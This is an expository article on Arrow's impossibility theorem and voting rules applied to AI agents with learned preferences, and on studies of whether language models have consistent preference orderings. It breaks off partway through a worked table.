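# Collective decisions among AI agents with learned preferences: which fairness conditions can be met

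## Rankings, voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its founders had elections and committees in mind, but AI researchers now use it when several AI agents have to act on one choice, or when a developer trains one model on the judgments of many people who disagree. Both cases require a method for combining rankings, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits how well any such method can do.

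Suppose three AI agents must pick one of three draft replies, a, b and c, to send to a customer, and their training has led them to rank the drafts differently. From best to worst, agent 1 ranks them a, b, c; agent 2 ranks them b, c, a; and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b. If they take a majority vote on each pair, a beats b because agents 1 and 3 prefer it, b beats c because agents 1 and 2 prefer it, and c beats a because agents 2 and 3 prefer it. The votes therefore don't produce a consistent ranking, even though each agent has one. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it.

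A program that compares two drafts, then compares the winner with the remaining draft, will still return an answer, but the answer depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with a and b, the final winner is c. If it starts with b and c, the winner is a, and if it starts with a and c, the winner is b. Whoever writes the program in effect chooses the reply by setting the order of comparisons, perhaps without noticing.

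An ordering is a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, that is complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). A profile lists all agents' orderings in one decision. An aggregation rule turns every admissible profile into a collective ranking, a winner or a probability distribution over options. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. There is none in the example of the three agents and their drafts.

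### Stated and learned orderings

Voters in an election write down their rankings, but researchers usually infer the rankings of AI agents, and of models that stand in for people. They collect choices between pairs of options and statistically fit an ordering that would explain them. Such a learned ordering differs from a stated one in ways that matter for aggregation.

The usual tool is a random utility model. It assumes that each option x has an average value μ<sub>x</sub> for the agent, that some random noise disturbs this value each time the agent looks at the option, and that the agent picks whichever option looks better at that moment. The shape of the noise fixes the formula. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the Bradley–Terry model from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on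 one side:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu_x - \mu_y)}}$$

The Thurstone model (in full, Thurstone–Mosteller) uses normally distributed noise instead. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, give each option's noise a variance of one half, so that the difference between two options has variance one and

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(\mu_x - \mu_y),$$

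where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Both formulas give 50% when the scores are equal. A gap of one point gives about 73% under Bradley–Terry and 84% under Thurstone, though the two use different units. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and sorting the options by score yields the learned ordering.

The accuracy of a preference model depends heavily on how many choices it is fitted to. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe a system that decides which organisation receives each donation to a food-donation non-profit. They collected roughly 100 comparisons from each donor, recipient, volunteer and employee and fitted a model to each person. The models predicted about nine in ten comparisons correctly. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors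 whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, gathered only 13 comparisons per respondent. According to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), this is too few to model individuals accurately, and the paper's experiment used one model per country instead.

Even a well-fitted ordering consists mostly of extrapolation. The food-donation models rank hundreds of recipients, and just two hundred recipients make 19,900 pairs, most of which voters were never asked to compare. The models score features, such as the distance between donor and recipient, so they can rank an organisation that no voter has considered. Language models require even more extrapolation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that preferences learned from a sparse set of comparisons must extend to new responses,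 new prompts and people who never gave any feedback.

The form of the fitted model also constrains the ordering. A model that scores options by their features must tie any two options that share all the features it uses. Any model that gives each option a single score produces a transitive ranking, whatever the data. Dong and colleagues show this with three responses in a cycle, each of which wins two thirds of its comparisons against the next. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate of two thirds requires a score gap of log 2. The three gaps would then add up to 3 log 2, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, so no set of scores fits these win rates.

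Pooling the three agents' votes on their drafts produces exactly these win rates. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled votes, with every pair appearing equally often, would give a, b and c the same score. Anyone who saw only the scores would mistake the three-way conflict for agreement that the drafts are equally good.

Scores can also be misread as amounts of value that can be added up across agents. Choices reveal only the gap between two options relative to the agent's noise, so doubling both changes nothing observable. An agent that chooses consistently therefore gets more widely spaced scores than an erratic one, whatever either has at stake. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people favour a younger patient over an older one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that treating the younger one is worth nine times as much to society. A choice may also reveal no preference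 at all. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, cites doctors whose prescribing changes as they tire over the day. In a model fitted to their late-afternoon decisions, the effects of fatigue would appear as medical opinion.

### Arrow's conditions

Earlier writers had taken particular voting procedures and studied their properties. Arrow started from the properties and asked which procedures have them. His conditions, in the form that is now standard, apply to a fixed set of options and a fixed list of agents:

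- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of orderings.
- Collective ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Unanimity, or the Pareto condition: if every agent strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every agent compares x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective compares them the same way in both.
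- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preference between two options becomes the collective preference for every pair and in every profile.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of agents greater than one. With only two options, majority voting satisfies all five, because a cycle requires at least three options.

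According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the first version of Arrow's theorem, in his 1950 paper, had two conditions in place of unanimity. Positive association requires that an option never fall in the collective ranking because agents have raised it in theirs. Citizens' sovereignty requires that no comparison be settled in advance, regardless of what the agents think. Arrow replaced these conditions with unanimity in the second edition of his book.

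Several of the conditions are stronger or stranger than they first appear. Under unrestricted domain, the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. With three agents and three options, each agent has 13 possible orderings, including ties, which makes 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed the condition because a designer who picks the rule before knowing the preferences has to allow for any of them. This reasoning fits quite well when the voting system is built for models that are still in training, but less well when the designer already knows that the fitted models can produce only certain kinds of ranking.

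A dictator in Arrow's sense is a member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whether or not that member has any power over the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Under majority voting Zelig is never on the losing side, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. On a committee of three, two agents that run on the same weights and always rank alike would each be dictators in the same sense. In their case the concern seems justified, because the third agent's strict preferences can never prevail against theirs.

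Independence is the condition people argue about most, and Arrow's own illustration added to the confusion. He described a candidate who dies after the polls close, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. In that example the preferences stay the same and an option disappears, whereas the formal condition keeps every option and compares two different profiles. Supporters often argue that rules that violate independence invite strategic voting. Critics object that "irrelevant" is a loaded word. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, independence would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

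### Why one agent ends up deciding everything

Arrow proved his theorem by showing that any group able to settle every comparison contains a smaller group with the same power, and so on down to one agent. Later proofs identify that agent directly. The first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) takes four steps. It starts by assuming a rule that satisfies all the conditions except, possibly, non-dictatorship.

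1. Pick an option b and take any profile in which every agent puts b either first or last. The collective must then put b first or last too, even if the agents split evenly. Suppose it did not, so that some a stood level with b or above it, and some c level with b or below it. Let every agent now move c above a. Since b sits at one end of every ranking, no agent has to change its comparison of a with b, or of b with c. By independence the collective keeps both of those comparisons, and by transitivity it has a at least level with c. But every agent now prefers c to a, so unanimity puts c above a, which is a contradiction.

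2. Start with b last in every agent's ranking. By unanimity it is last for the collective. Move b to the top of the agents' rankings, one agent after another. When the last agent has moved, b is first for the collective. At some agent's move, then, b left the bottom, and by step 1 it went straight to the top. Call this agent pivotal, and keep a note of the profiles just before and just after its move.

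3. Take two other options, a and c. Let the pivotal agent rank a above b and b above c. Every other agent leaves b at the end where it stood during the pivotal move, and orders a and c however it likes. On a against b, all agents now stand as they did just before the move, when the collective had b last, so a is above b. On b against c, they stand as they did just after it, when the collective had b first, so b is above c. Hence a is above c, whatever the other agents think of the two. By independence the same holds in every profile where the pivotal agent prefers a to c.

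4. The pairs that include b remain, for instance a and b. Run the argument again with c in the role of b. It yields an agent who dictates every pair without c, and that includes a and b. But in step 2 the pivotal agent's move, on its own, changed the collective ranking of a and b. If someone else dictated that pair, someone whose ranking had stood still, the change could not have happened. So the two are the same agent, and that agent is a dictator.

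Salvador Barberà first proved a lemma that gives the intuition for Arrow's theorem, and *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009) restates it for three candidates and two voters. Suppose one agent can swing the result between a and b, and the other can swing the result between b and c. Their votes between c and a can be fixed so that each agent can still vote either way on the pair it controls without making its own ranking inconsistent. Fixing those votes also fixes the collective result between c and a. Independence prevents the result on one pair from depending on votes on another, so the two agents can vote in a way that produces a cycle. A rule can avoid cycles in every case only if the same agent has every swing vote.

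Step 2 goes through the agents one at a time, so it needs a finite list. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) gives a new proof for strict rankings and notes that with infinitely many agents, unanimity and independence need not produce an individual dictator. This exception doesn't apply to committees of AI agents, which are finite. *A Straightforward Proof of Arrow's Theorem* (Fey, 2014) gives a seven-step proof that writes out a profile at every stage, and *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Liang) gives a version that the proof checker Lean verifies.

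### Four voting rules on one profile

Every practical rule breaks at least one of the conditions, and a small example is enough to see which. In one such example, agents 1, 2 and 3 rank three options a, b, c, and agents 4 and 5 rank them b, c, a.

Under plurality, each agent votes for its top option, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda rule, each option scores one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers its votes to the next remaining option on those ballots, and repeats until one option has a majority.

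Here a gets 6 Borda points (two from each of agents 1 to 3), b gets 7 (one from each of those three and two from each of the others) and c gets 2, so b wins under the Borda rule. The other rules all choose a, which has three of the five first places and beats both b and c by 3 to 2. This makes a the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each alternative, but the Borda rule does not choose it.

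If c is removed from the list, each ballot has only one point to give, so a gets 3, b gets 2, and a wins. c was never a serious contender, since all five agents prefer b to it. It affected the result only because agents 4 and 5 ranked it between b and a, which doubled b's lead over a on their ballots.

Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in agents' rankings rather than the removal of an option, so the table keeps all three options and changes only where some agents rank c. In every column, agents 1 to 3 prefer a to b and agents 4 and 5 prefer b to a. A rule that satisfied independence would therefore rank a and b in the same order all the way across its row.

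| Rule | Original profile | Agents 4 and 5 move c to last place | Agents 2 and 3 move c to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | a 3, b 2, c 0 | a 3, b 2, c 0 | b 2, c 2, a 1 |
| Borda (points) | b 7, a 6, c 2 | a 8, b 7, c 0 | c 6, b 5, a 4 |
| Copeland (contests won) | a 2, b 1, c 0 | a 2, b 1, c 0 | a 1, b 1, c 1 |
| Instant-runoff (last option standing first) | a, b, c | a, b, c | b, c, a |

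None of the four rules does. In the last column the majority preferences form a cycle, and the three rules that had looked well behaved fail. The Borda row also shows how agents can benefit from false reports. Suppose agents 4 and 5 really rank the options b, a, c. If they report this truthfully, a wins, but if they pretend to rank a last, their first choice, b, wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every rule that picks a single winner can reward false reports.

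Plurality and instant-runoff can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Suppose two agents rank a > b > c, two rank c > b > a, and one ranks b > a > c. Then b beats each rival by 3 to 2, but only one agent ranks it first, so it loses under plurality and is eliminated first under instant-runoff. The Borda rule elects b in this example.

The case for a winning in the original profile is that a majority prefers it to every other option. The case for b is that no agent ranks it last, while two rank a last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces disputes of this kind to Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. The dispute matters in AI training because the way developers process preference data can commit them to one voting rule or another, even though they hold no vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled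 comparisons, with enough data and no limit on the scores it can assign, ranks responses by their Borda scores. If the developer first replaces the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's choice, the model produces the Copeland ranking instead.

When agents' preferences are learned, the ballots themselves may be wrong. If each agent's model predicts the comparison of a with b correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the predicted votes reproduce the 3–2 majority for a only about 78% of the time. Kahng and colleagues asked which rules tend to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones. They proved that when two options are well apart in average Borda score, the chance that noise makes the Borda rule swap them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Other rules, such as Copeland's, follow the pairwise majorities whenever these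 form a ranking. Kahng and colleagues constructed a case with clear margins between the options in which any such rule is likely to put a pair in the wrong order.

That supports Borda, but the theorem does not help with a lead as thin as 7 to 6. It also assumes that errors scatter randomly around each voter's true ranking and are independent between voters, whereas models trained in the same way on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

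### Ways out

Each way around Arrow's theorem gives up one of its requirements. Restricting the rankings gives up unrestricted domain. If the options lie along a line and every agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite, pairwise majorities among an odd number of agents never form a cycle. Using scores that are comparable between agents gives up Arrow's assumption that a rule uses only rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that even limited comparisons, such as which agent gains more from a change, make more rules possible, but raw Bradley–Terry scores do not provide such comparisons. Randomising replaces the collective ordering with a probability for each option, as in the maximal lotteries that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies with a training method called Nash learning from human feedback. Dropping independence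 allows the Borda rule, which still satisfies a weaker version of that condition: its comparison of x and y does not change as long as each agent keeps both their order and the number of options between them. Giving up completeness allows collective rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked. The simplest such rule ranks one option above another only when all agents agree, so every agent has a veto. For the five agents, it would rank b above c and leave a unranked against both, and for the three agents with their draft replies, it would rank nothing.

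## Whether language models have a preference ordering to aggregate

Arrow's theorem assumes that every agent has a complete and transitive ranking. This needs checking for a language model, because nothing in its training directly forces its answers about a and b, b and c, and a and c to be consistent. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, gave 14 models multiple-choice questions on economic rationality, including transitivity, and found that models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. But those questions had correct answers, so a model's score does not show whether it has consistent preferences of its own.

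### Forced choices and a fitted utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, gave the model each prompt ten times with the usual randomness in its output (a sampling temperature of 1.0). They used the share of answers choosing outcome x over outcome y as the probability that the model prefers x to y.

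Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often and fitted a first set of utilities. They then repeatedly added pairs whose utilities were close in the current fit and whose outcomes had few comparisons so far. They fitted the utilities with a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome its own mean and variance. To test the utilities, they used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. Accuracy on these choices rose steadily with the scale of the language model.

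Completeness is hard to test this way, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" never leaves a pair unranked. As a proxy, Mazeika and colleagues measured confidence, meaning how consistently a model chose the same outcome when the question was repeated and the order of the options was swapped. Confidence rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam they used to measure capability. They acknowledged that a model could be confident in random preferences, so they also drew triples of outcomes at random and computed the probability that the model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A model that chose randomly within each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models the figure was below 1%.

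Two later studies used the same method on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religions, animal species, countries and policies). The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every fit. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to compare 144 classroom scenarios in pairs, presenting each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. Of the sampled triples, 99.78% were transitive, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the preferences.

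These numbers depend on which options the models compare. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each teaching principle: one that follows it, one neutral and one that violates it. Two thirds of his pairs therefore compare different kinds of scenario, and a model that could only tell good teaching from bad would judge most of those pairs consistently. The 500 outcomes also include very different options, such as an asteroid that devastates the Earth and a gift of $10. Agents that vote on draft replies face harder comparisons, because shortlisted drafts are usually all decent.

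### Cycles among close options

Language models acting as judges can become less consistent when the options are close in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of responses from three other models to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the gap in quality, which is close to the rate coin-flipping would produce.

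Averaging over many instructions removed the outright cycles from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, but its rankings of 20 models still depended on which baseline model they were compared with. Xu and colleagues got more stable rankings by comparing every pair of models and using a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into scores. This raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard of human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Better prompts seem to help less, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

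People's preferences also form cycles. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychological research which found that human cycles concentrate among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations of transitivity are rare once the analysis allows for noise. By that standard, a strong model's orderings look no worse than a voter's. Cycles among close options are still a problem, because those pairs often decide a vote.

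### Order, wording and the missing neutral answer

Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in 20 models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position. The models had to carry out the task they chose, either answering a question or starting on a piece of professional work. When two professional tasks were equally attractive, the odds that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first were 257 to 1. Models that reason before they answer had much smaller biases on average.

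Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that cycles become rarer as capability rises, with a correlation of −0.67 on the questions. But they counted cycles in the raw choices, with the order of each pair set at random, so a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as one that chooses at random. When they dropped the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions and was only −0.25 on the professional tasks, which with 13 models is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. The cause matters for aggregation, though, because asking about each pair in both orders cancels a position bias but does not remove a genuine cycle.

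Mazeika and colleagues interpret position effects more charitably, as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has no neutral answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers also found that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. Neither finding confirms their interpretation. Averaging cancels a position bias whatever its source, so it should improve the fit even if the model isn't indifferent. A fixed bias towards "A", added to a real difference in value, would also produce the same answers about the car, because it would outweigh a small difference but not a large one.

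The example also doesn't show that GPT-4o can compare a car with cash at all. An agent that is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take the money at $3,100. An agent with no view on how cars compare with cash might keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums. Arrow's conditions allow indifference but not incomparable options, and the example's steps of thousands of dollars are too coarse to distinguish the two.

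Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, added the neutral option that the forced choice leaves out. *Utility Engineering* had reported, in one of its most widely noticed findings, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint was "No preference", and it chose the midpoint every time. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. This is not an exact replication, because they averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates. *Utility Engineering* also notes that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright, and a neutral reply on such a sensitive subject could be a habit from safety training. Still, "all tied" is a valid ordering in Arrow's sense, and a voting rule would treat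 it very differently from a strict ranking of 11 countries, so whoever designs the ballot in effect chooses which of the two to count.

The evidence on whether wording changes models' preferences looks contradictory. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the text, relabelled the options and placed the questions among software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across all these changes. Changing the temperature made almost no difference to the fitted means (correlations above 0.99), while changing the number of repetitions mattered more. Khan and colleagues, who tested five models on opinion surveys, found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of a phrase, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The models' ratings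 of job applicants' cover letters also depended on whether the prompt cast the model as hiring manager, applicant or career coach.

Two rankings of hundreds of very different outcomes can be highly correlated even if many neighbouring outcomes swap places, and one such swap can be enough to change the winner.

### Whether the utility exists outside the questionnaire

Ford and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two kinds of question. Each model read a description of a person's tastes and estimated the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In separate prompts, it saw two priced offers and estimated how far one price would have to move to make the person indifferent between them. The two methods would agree if one set of dollar values lay behind a model's answers, but no model's answers fitted any single set. For hotels, the best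 possible fit missed by 19% to 45% of the typical price. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in only 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The order of the options therefore changes less between methods than the dollar amounts do, which is a reason to prefer rules that use only rankings.

Models' reports of their own preferences are even less reliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used models' diagnostic decisions to infer how heavily they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The decisions were fairly consistent, but every model struggled to describe the weights that explained them, or to adopt new ones on request. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites similar gaps between stated and revealed preferences, as well as research in which a model's apparent consistency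 depended strongly on how the researchers asked.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities motivate the models. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Blinded judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since what they produced when simply told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. These results are evidence against treating the utilities as goals, or as a measure of what an agent stands to lose in a vote. They are a weaker objection to aggregation itself, because a ballot needs only a ranking, and models that stand in for human judges need only predict how those people would rank the options.

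### Retraining a model on a simulated citizens' assembly

The ranking also depends on the persona the model adopts. Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. An "agent" in a profile is therefore a model together with its prompt. Without such prompts, models tend to agree. More capable models had more similar utilities, and the models' views on 150 American policy proposals clustered on the left.

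Mazeika and colleagues regarded that clustering as a bias and tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on a public question. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, which voted as each of six citizens on every question. The citizens' profiles were drawn from US census data and included age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. Each citizen was also assigned to the Democratic or Republican party with equal probability. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the share of votes for each outcome. A second term in the training objective kept its internal states on ordinary text close to those of the original model. After training on 10,196 questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on 2,550 test questions rose from 73.2%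 to 90.6%, and its policy preferences moved visibly away from the cluster.

The experiment shows that a fairly simple method can install a collective preference in a model. It is weaker evidence of what an assembly of people would want, because a single model simulated all the Americans on the panels, and they voted without deliberating. The panels were also small. If 60% of the simulated population prefers an outcome, six random members will give it a majority only 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time and vote the other way 18% of the time. The test questions were new pairs of mostly familiar outcomes, since each of the 373 outcomes appeared in about 68 questions.

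The assembly decides each pair by majority vote, with a new panel each time. It therefore satisfies independence, but its majorities can form a cycle, and a model with a consistent ordering cannot match every majority in a cycle.

### When the ranking is a probability distribution

A Thurstone model describes an agent as a probability distribution over rankings, because noise in the agent's values can reorder the options on each draw. Each draw gives a transitive ranking, but a language model asked about the three pairs among three options in separate prompts makes a separate draw for each pair. If the options have equal average values, its answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Occasional cycles are therefore compatible with an underlying ordering plus noise, but a cycle that persists however often the questions are repeated is not.

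Such a cycle could arise inside one language model. Suppose it answers at random as one of three personas, who rank the options as the three agents ranked their draft replies. Each persona is consistent, but the language model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each two thirds of the time. Neither a Thurstone model nor a Bradley–Terry model can fit those rates. The suspicion that the fitted utility is a product of the method is partly right, since the fitted ranking would be transitive even if the underlying preferences were not. The evidence for a real ordering comes from how well the fitted utility predicts held-out choices and from counts of cycles in the raw choices.

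A designer who has only distributions must decide what to give the voting rule as input. Sorting each agent's options by their means gives an ordinary profile of rankings, to which Arrow's theorem applies unchanged, but then a 51% preference counts as much as a certain one. Drawing one ranking per agent preserves the uncertainty but makes the result random. If three agents each rank x above y 90% of the time, independently, all three drawn rankings favour x about 73% of the time, and a majority favours y in nearly 3% of draws. The rule would respect unanimity in every draw and still sometimes choose y, even though every agent usually prefers x.

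The collective result can also be a probability distribution over rankings, such as the average of the agents' distributions. The group's probability of ranking x above y is then the average of the agents' probabilities for that pair, so other options don't affect it. If every agent ranks x above y with probability 1, so does the group, and every ranking drawn from the group's distribution is transitive. Averaging satisfies probabilistic versions of all of Arrow's conditions. But drawing a ranking from the average is equivalent to picking an agent at random and drawing a ranking from its distribution, even if all the other agents rank the options the opposite way.

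## Learned voter models in a self-driving car

In 2017, Noothigattu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab built the earliest large system in which learned models vote in place of people. They designed it for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which will kill someone whichever way it goes. They intended the vote only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do. Ethicists have no agreed principles for such cases, so the researchers proposed using people's answers to similar dilemmas to estimate what society would choose.

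### Four steps from answers to a decision

The data are 18,254,285 comparisons between two crash outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people (about 14 each) on the Moral Machine website. Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome with 23 numbers: one for whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, one for whether they are crossing legally, 20 for the count of each type of character (man, pregnant woman, female doctor, dog and so on), and one for the total count.

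In the second step, the researchers fitted a Thurstone model to each person. The model gives each feature a weight, and the average value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, μ<sub>x</sub> = β·x, where x lists the features and β the person's weights. Because the model is linear in this way, the search for the best-fitting weights can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best fit overall, which made it feasible to run the search 1.3 million times.

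A car has no time to poll 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the third step combines them in advance. Ideally, Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a single model that produces each ranking as often as the whole collection of voter models does. They found no straightforward way to compute one. Instead they looked for a model whose score for each outcome is as close as possible to the average of the voters' scores, and proved that averaging the weights achieves this:

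$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In the fourth step, the car multiplies the features of each available outcome by these average weights and picks the outcome with the highest total, without counting ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that almost any reasonable voting rule would accept the same outcome if the summary model is right about the population.

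### Why the voting rules agree

The summary model assigns a probability to every ranking of the available outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues treat this probability as the share of voters who hold the ranking, which turns the model into a profile. They prove that if the profile comes from a Thurstone or Plackett–Luce model, the option with the highest mean utility is among the winners under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule. Plackett–Luce extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. A rule is monotonic if moving a winner up on some ballots never makes it lose and never turns a loser into a winner. Plurality, Borda and Copeland meet all three conditions. Instant-runoff isn't monotonic, but it would pick the same option here because the option with the lowest mean has the fewest first places in every round.

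The proof rests on a relation called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, suppose a Plackett–Luce model puts a, b and c first with probabilities 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and fills second place from the remaining two in the same proportions. Sixty voters who match these probabilities exactly would hold the following rankings:

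| Ranking with a above b | Voters | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 | b, a, c | 15 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 6 | c, b, a | 4 |

The left-hand ranking is more common in every row, so a swap-dominates b. Suppose a monotonic and neutral rule chose b and rejected a. Now exchange a and b on the ballots of the 12 surplus voters on the left (5, 5 and 2 by row). On each of these ballots b moves up and a moves down, so by monotonicity the rule must still reject a. But the new profile is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so by neutrality the rule must now choose a. This is a contradiction, so a monotonic and neutral rule that chooses b must also choose a.

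It remains to show that a higher mean guarantees swap-dominance. Take any two values u > v. Under the Thurstone model, the probability density for a drawing u and b drawing v, divided by the density for the reverse, is

$$e^{2(u-v)(\mu_a-\mu_b)},$$

which is at least 1 whenever a has the higher mean. The other options' draws are independent of these two, so every ranking with a above b is at least as probable as its counterpart.

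Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extended the result to several other noise distributions and to more voting rules in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*. They think the agreement between rules justifies the choice, because a designer can then cite the good properties of all the rules.

### Removing options

The available outcomes differ from one crash to the next, so it would be awkward if the choice between two of them depended on whether a third happened to be available. Noothigattu and colleagues call a voting rule stable under a model if removing options never changes which of the remaining ones win, as long as at least one original winner remains. They proved that Borda and Copeland are stable under both the Thurstone and the Plackett–Luce model, because in these models both rules select exactly the options with the highest mean, and an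 option's mean doesn't depend on which others are available.

Neither rule is stable on unrestricted profiles. In the paper's counterexample, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda rule elects x, with an average of 3 points per ballot against 2.5 for y. Without u and v, y wins with 1.5 points against 1 for x. Copeland's rule also switches from x to y, because x had majorities only over u and v.

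Plurality can be unstable even when swap-dominance ranks all the options. In the paper's example, a and b tie with 45% of first places each, but 55% of voters prefer a to b. Both win when c is on the list, but only a wins if c is removed. Neither the Thurstone nor the Plackett–Luce model can produce this tie, because an option with a higher mean always gets more first places.

Fioravanti and colleagues found a similar contrast for seven more elaborate rules, including Kemeny's and Dodgson's. On unrestricted profiles, these rules can elect one option and reject another that a majority prefers to it, but all seven choose the same winners on profiles from a single random utility model of the usual kinds.

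### What the average conceals

These results avoid Arrow's theorem by restricting the domain, but the restriction comes from the third step and not from the voters. The real population is a mixture of 1.3 million models, and a mixture of Thurstone models need not resemble any single Thurstone model. Three voters are enough to show the difference:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 23 | 11 | 0 |
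| Voter 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Voter 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 11 | 10.3 | 10 |

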